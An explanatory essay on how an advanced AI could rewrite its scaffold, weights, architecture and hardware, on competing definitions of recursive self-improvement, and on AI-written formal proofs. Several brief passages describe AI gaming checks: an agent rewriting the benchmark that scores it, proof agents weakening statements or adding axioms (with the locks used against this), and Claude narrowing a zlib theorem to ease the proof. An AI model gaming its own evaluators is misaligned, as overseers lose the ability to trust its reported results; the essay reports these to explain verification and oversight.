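# How a superintelligent AI could rewrite its own software and design its successors

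## The parts of an AI system that could be changed

An artificial superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks, including AI research. None exists as of December 2026. If one did, it would by definition be better than its makers at improving AI systems, and it could improve its own parts.

Today's systems beat skilled people at some of this work and lag behind them at the rest. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 account by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a test in which Claude has to speed up code that trains a small AI model while still passing the same correctness checks. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code run four times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast. But people had set the goal and the scoring method beforehand, and Anthropic still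 saw large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals are worth pursuing. Recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic defines as an AI designing its own successor without human help, had not yet been achieved.

### A short program and a very large file

Present AI systems are built around a neural network, a mathematical function that turns input numbers into output numbers through a long series of simple operations, mostly multiplications and additions. The architecture is the fixed plan of those operations. The weights are the adjustable numbers that the plan multiplies by, and most of what the system can do depends on them. The source code that defines the model is short and holds little of that ability, so it is mostly wrong to picture a present system improving itself as a programmer editing its own source code.

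In *microgpt*, a February 2026 post, the researcher Andrej Karpathy fitted a complete language model into 200 lines of plain Python. A language model predicts the next token, which is usually a word or a piece of a word but in this program is a single letter. The program learns from about 32,000 first names by adjusting its 4,192 weights, which start as random numbers. This process is called training. The program takes a name, predicts each letter from the letters before it, and computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct letter. It then works out whether increasing each weight slightly would raise or lower the loss, and nudges each weight in the direction that lowers it. After 1,000 rounds, which take about a minute on a laptop, the loss has fallen from around 3.3 to around 2.37. The probability given to the correct letter has risen from 1 in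 27, equivalent to a blind guess among the 27 symbols, to roughly 1 in 11.

Inference means running the trained network. The weights stay fixed while the program generates one token at a time and feeds each one back in as input. Karpathy's program generates plausible names this way, such as "vialan".

Commercial models run the same loop on a much larger scale. In April 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that anyone can download. Its larger version has 1.6 trillion weights and learned from 33 trillion tokens, according to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). DeepSeek's download page lists a handful of files no bigger than 13 kilobytes and a few folders of code, alongside dozens of weight files of 13.9 gigabytes each.

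Nobody wrote the contents of those large files. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, contrasts AI systems with ordinary software, where a video game character says a line because a programmer put it there. When a language model summarises a document, its developers cannot say precisely why it used one word rather than another. Amodei quotes his colleague Chris Olah's remark that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers choose the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and the mechanisms inside the network emerge from those choices.

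The layers described below are those of AI systems in 2026. A superintelligence might work quite differently, with more of its competence in code that people could read.

### The layers and their test times

A network by itself only turns text into more text. An agent is a model that ordinary software runs in a loop, so that the model's output can open a file or start a program and the result comes back as new input. To compare models or agents, developers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, SWE-bench supplies a real code base and bug report, and the model's fix has to pass the project's tests. Compute means computing power, and researchers often measure it in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour of use of one graphics processor, the kind of chip that does most AI work.

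The times in this table are rough, and the larger the system, the longer they get.

| Layer | A typical change | Time to test it | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Edit a prompt or a tool | Seconds for one trial, hours for a benchmark | Restore the old text |
| Weights | Train the finished model a little further | Hours to days | Reload the old file |
| Architecture | Alter how the network handles long inputs | Hours on a small model, weeks or months at full size | Return to the old model |
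| Training pipeline and data | Change the mix of texts | Minutes on a tiny model, weeks or months at full size | Train again without the change |
| Serving software | Store and reuse earlier computation | Minutes to hours | Restart the old version |
| Compilers and operating systems | Rewrite the code for one chip operation | Minutes to days | Reinstall the old version |
| Chips | Design a new chip or build a plant | A year or more for a chip, several for a plant | Mostly impossible |

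As a running example, suppose a coding agent is too slow. It takes forty minutes to fix a bug, with fifteen spent running the project's tests and twenty-five on the model's reading and writing. A change at any layer of the system could shorten the wait.

### Scaffold and weights

The scaffold is the software around the model that turns it into an agent. *SIA* (2026), a paper on a system that modifies both its scaffold and its weights, lists the usual contents: the system prompt (standing instructions in plain language), the code that passes the model's requests to tools, the rule for retrying after a failure, and the code that picks the final answer from the output. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, adds that some agents create new tools and keep them for later tasks. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) compare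 the weights to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to the workshop, where a sharper tool lets the same hands do more without making them more dexterous.

The intuitive picture of an AI editing its own code is right for the scaffold, which is text that the agent can read and rewrite without changing the weights. For the slow agent, the obvious edit is to run only the tests that a given fix could affect, which might cut fifteen minutes to two. Another is to stop the model from deliberating over trivial steps. DeepSeek's model card (2026) describes three modes, from quick answers to extended reasoning, and a scaffold can choose among them at each step. The scaffold could also pass easy steps to the smaller version of the model, which uses 13 billion of its weights for each token, compared with 49 billion for the larger. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the smaller version matches the larger on several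 agent benchmarks but falls behind on the hardest tasks, so the scaffold would need a good way to tell which steps are easy.

A developer can tell within seconds whether an edited scaffold runs. Finding out whether it is better takes longer, because fixing one bug faster may be luck and a full benchmark can take hours. The developer can undo the edit by restoring the previous text, but this does not reverse what the agent did in the meantime, such as deleting a customer's files.

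Developers usually change the weights by training the model further. Karpathy describes the two standard forms. In supervised fine-tuning, developers replace the original documents with curated conversations and continue training the same way. In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The slow agent's developers could score a correct fix higher when the model reaches it in fewer tokens. If that works, the agent will spend less than twenty-five minutes reading and writing, without any change to the scaffold.

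Training can change a model in ways developers didn't intend, and these changes are hard to find. An edit to a program shows up as a few altered lines, but a round of training can slightly shift billions of numerical weights, and researchers can so far read only part of what those weights encode. A model that has learned to be brief may also have learned to skip checks. Developers therefore test new weights by running benchmarks for hours or days, but learn only about the behavior the benchmarks cover. They can restore the old model exactly from its saved file, but this undoes the good changes along with the bad, because nobody can reliably remove one learned behavior and keep the rest.

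### Architecture and training

Changing a model's architecture is a more fundamental change, because weights from one architecture generally do not fit another and the new model has to be trained again.

DeepSeek-V4's architecture is designed to reduce the kind of slowness in the example. To predict the next token, a standard network compares the current one with stored records of all the earlier tokens, an operation called attention. Longer texts produce more records, and a coding agent working on a large code base has to process a very long text. DeepSeek's engineers made some layers of the network merge neighbouring records and consult only a selection of the merged records. Other layers merge far more heavily and consult all the merged records. DeepSeek estimates that, with a million tokens of text, the new model needs 27% of the arithmetic per token that its predecessor needed, and 10%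 of the storage for the records. Waiting time may not fall in proportion, and the gain is smaller with short texts.

Researchers try such ideas on small models first. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) compares designs for networks that use only some of their parts for each token. A single test took about 2 GPU-hours for a model with 10 million weights and about 108 for one with 300 million. The main experiments took roughly 32,000 in total.

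Small tests can mislead. One idea in the DeepSeek report, hyper-connections, widens the stream of numbers that passes from layer to layer into several parallel streams, which a matrix mixes at each step. Earlier work had found that this could improve models, but when DeepSeek's engineers stacked many such layers, training often became numerically unstable. Tests on shallow networks alone might have missed this problem. The engineers fixed it by restricting each mixing matrix to non-negative entries, with every row and column summing to 1. Such a matrix cannot amplify the signal passing through it, and neither can the product of any number of them, so the signal is not amplified however many layers are stacked.

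The training pipeline is the code, data and procedures that produce the weights. One fix for the slow agent here might be to add many records of quick, efficient debugging to the training texts and remove the rambling ones, so that every later model starts out debugging more efficiently. *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to blend text from different domains, gives an idea of how much computing it takes to test a change in the data. Training a model with 30 million weights took 0.2 GPU-hours, or 12 minutes on one chip. A model with 1 billion weights took 233 GPU-hours, about 15 hours on 16 chips, and one with 4 billion took 1,700, a little over two days on 32 chips.

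The whole LinMix project used about 51,000 GPU-hours, which is a lot for a university group but almost nothing for a leading company. The largest AI data centre known to the research group Epoch AI by mid-2026 has the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and in theory it could supply 51,000 GPU-hours in under five minutes. It could not finish a large training run in that time, however, because each training step starts from the weights produced by the previous one.

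Testing a change on a full-size model takes weeks or months. Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020. It also estimated that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a run started later with better chips and algorithms would overtake them. If the trend continues, developers would reach that limit around 2027, with an estimated range of 2025 to 2029.

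Because a failed run at that scale is so expensive, developers do most of their searching beforehand. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, point out that companies also spend research compute on experiments at various scales, on generating artificial training data and on models they never release. If the final model disappoints, its developer can go back to the previous one the same day, but can't recover the months and compute that went into the new one.

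### Serving software, compilers and operating systems

Serving software runs the finished model for its users. It is separate from the weights, and DeepSeek's download page gives commands for starting the same model with either vLLM or SGLang. Work at this layer mostly aims to reduce wasted computation. A coding agent sends the same instructions and much of the same code to the model at every step, and a simple server would process all of it again each time. DeepSeek's own serving system keeps the attention records for this shared opening text on disk and reuses them. Karpathy mentions other methods, including handling many users' requests together and speculative decoding, in which a process that needs little computation drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass.

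Some of these changes leave the model's answers essentially the same, so they are easy to test. An engineer replays old requests and compares the outputs and response times, which takes minutes or hours. Storing the weights with fewer digits also saves memory and time, but it can alter the answers, so it must be tested on the same benchmarks as a change to the weights. If anything goes wrong, the engineer restarts the old version.

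The serving software depends on compilers, which translate human-readable code into instructions for a chip, and on the operating system, which divides memory, files and processors among programs. AI engineers also write kernels, small programs that carry out one operation on a graphics processor as fast as possible. To speed up the slow agent, they might combine several operations into one kernel. DeepSeek did this for the part of its network that spreads over many chips, so that the chips calculate, exchange data and read memory at the same time and spend less time waiting.

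A gain at this layer may speed up training without shortening the user's wait. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) reports that custom kernels and a new way of dividing the training work among chips made training up to 1.71 times as fast on the American supercomputer Aurora. A speedup like this would make the next version of an agent available sooner, but the current version would still take just as long to fix a bug.

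A kernel compiles in seconds or minutes, and an engineer can check its results against those of the slower code it replaces. But mistakes at this level spread widely because so much other software depends on it. Anthropic reports that a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tried one environment setting after another and traced the fault to an obscure debugging flag in about two hours, when a person would normally have needed two or three days.

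### Chips

Hardware is the only layer that can't be changed by writing code. The slow agent's owner can rent more chips of an existing kind within minutes, if any are available, and that helps when many users are competing for the same machines. Getting a chip that suits the model better takes much longer. For example, DeepSeek-V4 stores many of its weights as 4-bit numbers and multiplies them by 8-bit ones. According to its technical report, current chips do this no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers, but future chips could in theory do it a third more efficiently.

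Engineers simulate chip designs in software, but a new chip still takes a year or more to design and manufacture, and a new plant takes several years to build. Hardware is also far more expensive to change than software. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of that largest data centre at $35 billion. Once the factory has made a chip, its owner cannot revert a bad design to an earlier version, and can only work around the flaw in software or buy different hardware.

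A change at one layer often requires changes at others. DeepSeek's new attention design needed new serving software, because the merged records come in several shapes and the old storage scheme was designed for only one. The restricted mixing matrices needed their own kernels to keep their overhead low, and a new training algorithm needed a new way of dividing its work among the chips. To return to the old attention design, a developer would have to retrain the model and restore the old storage code.

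## What counts as recursive self-improvement

Engineers make most of these changes today, often with help from AI. An AI system that made them all would be improving itself in the everyday sense. "Recursive" suggests that each improvement should also make the system better at finding the next. Researchers and companies disagree about how strong that effect has to be, and about whether the term still applies if people take part in the work.

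### Good's argument and its missing step

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing, gave the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It has four steps:

1. Suppose that a machine far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So this machine could design even better machines.
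4. An "intelligence explosion" would then follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

The third step holds if people designed the first machine. As the philosopher David Chalmers explains in *The Singularity* (2010), a machine that is better at design than people can produce something better than the best machine people can make. Since people made the first machine, it can produce something better than itself.

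An intelligence explosion does not necessarily follow once a machine can design a better one, though Good wrote that it "unquestionably" would. The new machine may be only slightly better, or may take a very long time to design. Suppose the first machine is 10% more capable than its designer, the second is 5% better than the first, the third is 2.5% better than the second, and so on. Every machine is better than the one before, but none is ever more than about 21% more capable than the original designer. Or suppose each machine is 10% better than the last but takes twice as long to design, starting with one year for the first. The tenth arrives after 1,023 years and is about 2.6 times as capable as the original designer.

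Chalmers supplies the premise that Good needed, the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. His argument that AI+ (a system more intelligent than any human) will lead to AI++ (one as far beyond the smartest human as that human is beyond a mouse) depends on this thesis. The first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator by some amount. If every system can create a successor that improves on it by at least that much, enough generations will reach AI++, unless a disaster, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention stops them.

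The thesis could fail if intelligence has an upper limit, if returns diminish (Chalmers gives the example of successive gains of 10%, 5% and 2.5%), or if more intelligent systems aren't better designers. Whether it holds also depends on the choice of scale, because steps that look equal on one measure of intelligence shrink on a logarithmic one. But the argument only needs the thesis to hold for one type of system, for enough generations to reach superintelligence (say, a hundred).

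Chalmers restates the argument without assuming that intelligence is a single quantity. His version applies to any ability that helps to create systems with more of that ability, such as programming. If programming ability grew explosively, other abilities would grow with it only to the extent that they are correlated with it. He thinks scientific ability is more likely than happiness to be correlated in this way.

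Chalmers also distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which machines think faster but not better. If human-level AI systems take two years to double the speed of the chips they run on, the next doubling takes them one year, the next six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Physical limits rule out infinite speed, but Chalmers thinks both speed and intelligence could go far beyond the human level before reaching those limits.

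### One bond or compound interest

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" is more recent than Good's argument. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising and perhaps coining it. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) listed "recursive self-enhancement" among the reasons why AI systems might far surpass the human level, and do so very quickly. He went further in the post *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), arguing that if a process that is good at improving other processes starts to work on itself, it should either stall or "FOOM", his word for runaway growth. He thought progress at a human pace extremely unlikely.

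Four days later, Yudkowsky (2008) used a financial analogy in *Sustained Strong Recursion* to explain what he meant by recursion. Someone who earns $100,000 a year buys a single $10,000 bond, which pays $500 a year, and spends the interest. After *t* years they have earned 100,500*t* dollars instead of 100,000*t*, so their total earnings still grow linearly. The growth becomes exponential only if they keep reinvesting the interest in more bonds.

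Yudkowsky starts with a process whose output depends on elapsed time, *y* = *F*(*t*). Adding recursion turns this into *dy/dt* = *F*(*y*), so the rate of progress depends on the progress already made. How *y* grows depends on *F*. If *F*(*y*) is *e* to the power *y*, then *y* reaches infinity in a finite time. If *F* levels off, progress settles into a steady pace.

Yudkowsky then proposed a test in which Intel's engineers in 2008 had to work with computers from 1998, or received computers from 2018 in sealed boxes so that they couldn't copy the technology. Chips were doubling in power about every 18 months, and he guessed that the older computers would lengthen this to something like 19 months and the newer ones would shorten it to something like 17. Computers did help to design computers, but the feedback was weak. If the engineers were software running on their own chips, chips six doublings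 ahead would make them work 64 times as fast.

In the discussion under the post, the economist Robin Hanson objected that "recursive" was being used in two senses. It could mean accelerating growth, or a loop in which each factor encourages the next, and such loops don't always accelerate. He also asked where a "fractional" effect ends and a "tremendous" one begins. Yudkowsky replied that recursion is a difference between two versions of a system, and that asking whether Intel "is recursive" misses this. Hanson had a point about the word, since Yudkowsky never set a threshold. But the test works without one, because it involves changing the quality of the tools and measuring how much the pace of improvement changes.

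### Six terms that people confuse

Much of the confusion comes from using one phrase for several different things.

| Term | What it requires | What it does not require |
|---|---|---|
| Self-modification | A system changes its own parts | Any benefit from the change |
| Self-improvement | The change makes the system better by some measure | Greater skill at making further improvements |
| Recursive self-improvement | The improved system is better at making the next improvement | Gains that stay large |
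| Full automation of AI research | AI does all the work of improving AI | Faster progress than before |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | Progress keeps speeding up without growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs | The absence of people |
| Intelligence explosion | Capability rises very rapidly and compounds; in some formal models it becomes infinite in finite time | Equal gains in every ability |

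Full automation of AI research and accelerating progress can each occur without the other. If a company replaced all its researchers with AI systems that did the same work at the same speed and cost, it would have fully automated AI research, but progress would continue at the old pace. AI that did only part of the work could speed it up enough for progress to keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues cite Good as someone who treated full automation as sufficient for an explosion. In their models, an explosion may not follow, either because new ideas become harder to find or because research runs short of something else, such as computing power for experiments.

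Cunningham and colleagues speak of self-sustaining acceleration only if the growth rate itself rises as the technology improves, with outside inputs fixed. AI progress of 10% a year, every year, compounds but does not accelerate, because the growth rate stays the same. In their models, self-sustaining acceleration happens when a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency raises the rate of new improvements by more than 1%.

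Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes three milestones of full automation from the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. At "adequacy", an industry without any humans can just barely produce something. At "parity", removing the AI systems would slow progress more than removing the humans. At "supremacy", removing the humans would speed up progress. An AI company could pass the first milestone and still have good reason to keep its research staff.

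### Three rival uses

People use the term "recursive self-improvement" in different ways, according to a 2026 note by two researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Elon Musk use it for any feedback loop in which models' abilities help improve models. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, requires full autonomy. Clark has since distinguished this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI companies compounds.

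People who define recursive self-improvement differently can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same fact. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). By "leading", the company meant that Claude could complete most of a given task from a general instruction, under human supervision. This is recursive self-improvement if any feedback counts, but not if the term requires full autonomy. If the term requires faster-than-exponential growth, the 26% figure can't show whether this qualifies, because it measures a share of the work rather than the rate of progress.

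Others define the term more narrowly. In *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, Lermen argues that Yudkowsky in 2008 meant an AI rewriting the algorithm it was running on, and that automated AI research is something else. A forum post, *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, makes a similar distinction. In its "easy" version, AIs replace human researchers and develop other, better AI systems. In its "hard" version, a system creates a more efficient version of itself with exactly the same memories and goals. The easy version fits current technology better because nobody can yet edit weights like source code.

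The loosest definition is the least useful because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, almost any technology has contributed to its own improvement. Full autonomy matters a great deal for human control, since people who take no part in the work have fewer chances to notice a mistake, but it does not determine how fast progress will be. Good's argument depends on machines getting better at designing machines, which can be tested. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia et al., 2026), a survey of AI agents that control robots, counts a change as recursive only if it alters the process that produces improvements. To demonstrate such a change, researchers have to show that the new process makes a better next improvement than the old one would have. Most of the work in the survey achieves self-improvement, but few systems make a recursive change.

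### What improves, and who checks it

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, classified 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 along two axes, one of which is what the system improves. In 393 papers, the system improves its behaviour during use, for example when a model revises its answers or an agent rewrites its scaffold. In 340, the system helps train the weights by generating data or scores. Another 318 are about improving the evaluator, meaning whatever decides that one version is better than another, and 139 are about AI that does AI research. The remaining 60 cover theory, limits and safety.

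The other axis is how closed the loop is. With a human in the loop, a person reviews every change. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal such as a test result guides the changes, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, checks and applies its own changes without human review. Nearly all the papers belong to the middle group.

Chen and colleagues also separate bounded self-refinement, in which a fixed outside evaluator judges the changes, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which the system can also change the criteria or the improvement process. A coding agent that rewrites its scaffold to score higher on a fixed benchmark is doing bounded self-refinement. If the agent could also rewrite the benchmark, a rising score might mean only that the benchmark had become easier. Chen and colleagues found few closed loops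 of any kind, and they worry most about those that rewrite their own evaluators.

These counts cover only published research, and the companies doing the most advanced work publish only some of it. The classification also treats each improvement separately. A system that improved its answers, then its evaluator and then its research methods would appear in three categories, with no record of whether each step had made the next one possible. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this gap, which is serious for anyone trying to count recursive systems.

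### Four hard cases

An optimising compiler can translate its own source code into faster machine code. This is self-improvement, but it is not recursive. The new copy runs faster but applies the same rules, so it translates every program exactly as before. If it compiles its source code again, it produces an identical compiler, with no further gain. Yudkowsky compares this to buying a single bond. The faster compiler may still save its human developers some time when they write the next version, but that is a different, much weaker loop that depends on people.

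**A model that speeds up the training of its successor.** In a real training pipeline, a speedup like the one Claude Mythos Preview achieved on a small model's training code would deliver the next model sooner or allow a better one for the same compute. This is feedback, but it is recursive only if the successor is better at the next round of improvement. A successor with the same skills would probably find a smaller speedup, because the easiest savings would be gone. The test used by Dong and colleagues fits this case well. It would give the old and new models the same code and compute, and compare the speedups they find.

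The slow coding agent could cut its testing time by editing its scaffold while its model's weights stay frozen. Chen and colleagues consider this the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself, and it counts as self-improvement if "self" means the whole agent and not just the network. It could also be recursive, since quicker tests would let the agent try more scaffold edits in a day, but the frozen weights limit how good those edits can be. Giving the same model more time to think about each bug is different. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* that extra computation typically leaves no lasting change, so the next task starts from the same point.

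**A company whose staff use AI.** John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told reporters that this kind of recursive self-improvement has been going on for years, because people use each generation of models to help write the code for the next. He is right on the loosest definition. The company could measure how strong the feedback is by running a version of Yudkowsky's Intel test, in which some teams work with last year's models and their progress is compared with that of the other teams. Overall growth would not be enough to measure it, because if the company had also hired more researchers and bought more chips, progress might have sped up without any help from AI.

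### Is there a "self" to improve?

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (November 2026), Salvaggio asks what the "self" refers to. Today's AI agents are many copies with the same training, and what they can do depends on where one draws the boundary around the system. Each self-improvement loop also relies on an automatic signal instead of human judgement. Salvaggio compares a fully closed loop to a microphone next to its own loudspeaker, where the sound feeds back until it turns into noise. He thinks the loop needs variety from outside.

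This is a fair objection to the word "self". A newly trained model may contain none of the weights of the model that helped design it, and hundreds of copies of one model may have shared the work with people and ordinary software. But Good's argument requires only machines that design better machines, and in Chalmers's chain each system creates a different one. If better AI leads to faster improvement of AI, progress can compound whether one program, many copies of it or a company full of people does the work. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) makes a related argument that the unit of progress is the loop, not the model. Identity does matter when asking whether a successor keeps the goals of the system that built it.

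Salvaggio's point about outside signals is harder to answer. *MetaRSI / RSI2* concedes that a model is unlikely to write good training data about things it does not know, and that a fixed verifier sets a fixed ceiling. Salvaggio also cites an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents worked on research questions from human papers not yet published, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents could do the engineering, but they failed badly at the rest. They did not use feedback well or start again when an approach had clearly failed.

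This evidence is about the models of mid-2026. A superintelligence would by definition be better than people at choosing hypotheses and abandoning bad ones, but it would still need new information. A loop that includes experiments, working programs or measurements of real hardware can supply some of it. Salvaggio's microphone analogy fits a model that only grades its own text, but it fits poorly when a system can run its code and find that it crashes.

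## Writing and debugging programs that are known to be correct

A system that runs its own code finds out immediately if the code crashes, but it may never notice if the code runs smoothly and gives wrong answers. To catch wrong answers, it needs a specification, which states what the program must do, and a way to check the program against it. An AI that rewrote its own compilers and training code would need both more than most programmers do, because later versions of the AI could inherit its mistakes.

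### Program synthesis and the debugging loop

Program synthesis is the automatic search for a program that meets a specification. The crudest method tries every possible program, shortest first, until one passes. It works only for tiny programs, because 50 symbols can form nearly 10^17 different ten-symbol texts. Language models make the search practical by proposing code that resembles what people have written for similar purposes. An agent runs the proposed code, reads the error messages and tries again.

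At that point the search has become debugging. The programmer reproduces the fault, finds the code responsible, forms a hypothesis about the cause, patches the code and reruns the tests. If a test fails, the programmer forms a new hypothesis and tries again. Reproducing the fault matters because a crash that stops after a patch may have stopped by chance.

According to Anthropic, Claude had little more than some text and access to the computing cluster when it traced the crashing training jobs to a debugging flag. Each time Claude changed a setting, it was testing whether that setting caused the crash. After isolating the flag, Claude reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. A more intelligent system might guess the right setting the first time, but it would still have to run a job to be sure.

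AI has another advantage when a fault has hundreds of separate causes. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of API errors (failed requests from one program to another) by a measured factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge guessed that a person would have needed four years, partly because people struggle to keep so much unfamiliar code in mind.

Anthropic also has Claude review every proposed change to its code. When the company tested this reviewer on old changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. This is an improvement, because Anthropic's engineers had let all of those bugs through, but the reviewer would still have missed most of them.

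### A sorting routine that passes its tests

Suppose an AI writes a routine to sort a list of numbers. The routine inserts the numbers one at a time into a new list, each just before the first larger number. Its one mistake is that it skips any number already in the new list.

The AI tests its sorting routine on three lists. The routine turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3, turns 9, −4 into −4, 9, and leaves an empty list empty. All three tests pass, but the routine would turn 2, 1, 2 into 1, 2, dropping one of the 2s.

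A strong enough specification would expose the fault, but the obvious one, that the output must be in ascending order, is too weak.

| Specification | Routine that drops repeats | Routine that always returns an empty list |
|---|---|---|
| The output is in ascending order | Passes | Passes |
| It also contains the same values as the input | Passes | Fails |
| It also contains each value the same number of times | Fails | Fails |

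If *a* is the input list and *b* the output list, the full specification has two conditions:

- *b*(*i*) ≤ *b*(*i* + 1) for every position *i* except the last
- count(*v*, *b*) = count(*v*, *a*) for every value *v*

For the input 2, 1, 2, the number 2 occurs twice in *a* and once in *b*, which violates the second condition.

With this specification, a computer can generate thousands of random lists and check every output. It would soon generate a list with a repeated number. But it could never try every list, because there are more than 10^96 lists of ten 32-bit numbers. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) also describes runtime checks, which test the conditions every time the finished program runs. These checks slow the program somewhat, and they catch a violation when it happens but cannot show in advance that none will happen.

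A proof covers every possible input. For a corrected routine that never skips a number, the proof goes like this. Before the routine starts, the new list is empty, so it is in order and contains exactly the numbers processed so far. If this is true after *k* numbers, inserting the next one in the right place keeps the list in order and adds one copy of that number, so it is also true after *k* + 1. It is therefore true at the end, however long the list is. A programmer who tried to prove the faulty routine correct would get stuck at the line with the bug, because the proof needs the routine to add one copy of each number and sometimes it adds none.

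### From twenty person-years to a weekly project

People make mistakes in long proofs too, so they use proof assistants, programs that check proofs mechanically. The proof has to spell out every step, and a small component called the kernel accepts or rejects each one. Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean are widely used proof assistants.

For a long time, proving software correct took too much work for all but a few projects. One of the first large successes was CompCert, a compiler for the C language, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Its proofs are eight times as long as the compiler itself, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). The core of the operating system seL4 took even more work. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that its 8,700 lines of C needed 200,000 lines of proof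 and 20 person-years, which works out to about 435 lines of verified code for each year of expert labour.

Language models suit this work because it does little harm if they write nonsense, as Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction*. The checker rejects an invalid proof, and the model tries again. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an early version of Claude Code that could complete many complex proof steps but still needed a human "project manager".

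By February 2026, a general-purpose Claude model had rewritten zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean with minimal human guidance, as Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), describes in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* Claude then proved that compressing data and decompressing the result always returns the original data, at every compression level. The conference organiser AI Engineer (2026) reports that the conversion took about a week and the proof ran to 32,000 lines. The theorem covers only data smaller than one gibibyte, although the plain-language requirement had no such limit. De Moura explains that Claude chose the limit because it made the proof easier to finish.

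Small verification tasks are now nearly solved. The best model in the original 2025 evaluation of VERINA, a benchmark of 189 tasks, proved 4.9% of them on the first attempt. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan et al., 2026) describes EasyProver, a scaffold around Anthropic's Fable 5 model that settled all 189 by proving either the statement or its negation.

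EasyProver divides the work among many agents. A parent agent starts child agents, which try different strategies or prove intermediate results and can start child agents of their own. A child may fail dozens of times before it succeeds, but it returns only the finished result, so the failures don't take up space in the parent's limited working text. The hardest proofs used more than 300 agents. An agent might cheat by weakening the statement it has to prove, leaving a gap or adding a convenient axiom. To prevent this, the system locks the statement, and a separate program checks the final file for gaps and forbidden axioms.

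Ganguly and colleagues also built a harder test from Rust programs, which they translated into Lean. A proof about such code has to deal with details that a mathematician would ignore. For example, it must show that the sum of two numbers never becomes too large to fit into 32 bits. Given 30 minutes per statement, EasyProver proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000. It proved 84.1% of the statements about special cases but only 31.0% of the explicit contracts.

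In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Many such libraries already have fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of machine-generated inputs to try to make it fail. As OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains, the researchers turned these tests into specifications. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a failure, and found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. The proofs cover the compiled machine code, so a faulty compiler could not invalidate them.

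The proofs for the libraries come to about 180 million lines, 900 times as many as the proof of seL4. Proofs are still far longer than programs, but expert labour no longer limits how many lines anyone can write. However, the library proofs mostly rule out memory errors, while the seL4 proof shows that the code does what its specification requires. A library that returns the wrong answer without causing a memory error could therefore pass.

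### What no program can decide

Even if AI systems can prove a great deal, two theorems show that no checker can determine for every program whether it is correct.

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. No algorithm can do this correctly, in finite time, for every program and input. If one could, we could use it to write a program *D* that takes the text of a program and checks whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If the algorithm's answer is yes, *D* runs forever. If the answer is no, *D* stops. When we run *D* on its own text, it therefore runs forever if the answer is that it will stop, and stops if the answer is that it won't. The answer is wrong either way, so the algorithm can't exist.

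Rice's theorem, from 1951, extends this result by showing that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right yes-or-no answer for every program. A property is semantic if it depends only on the inputs on which a program stops and the outputs it gives. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not.

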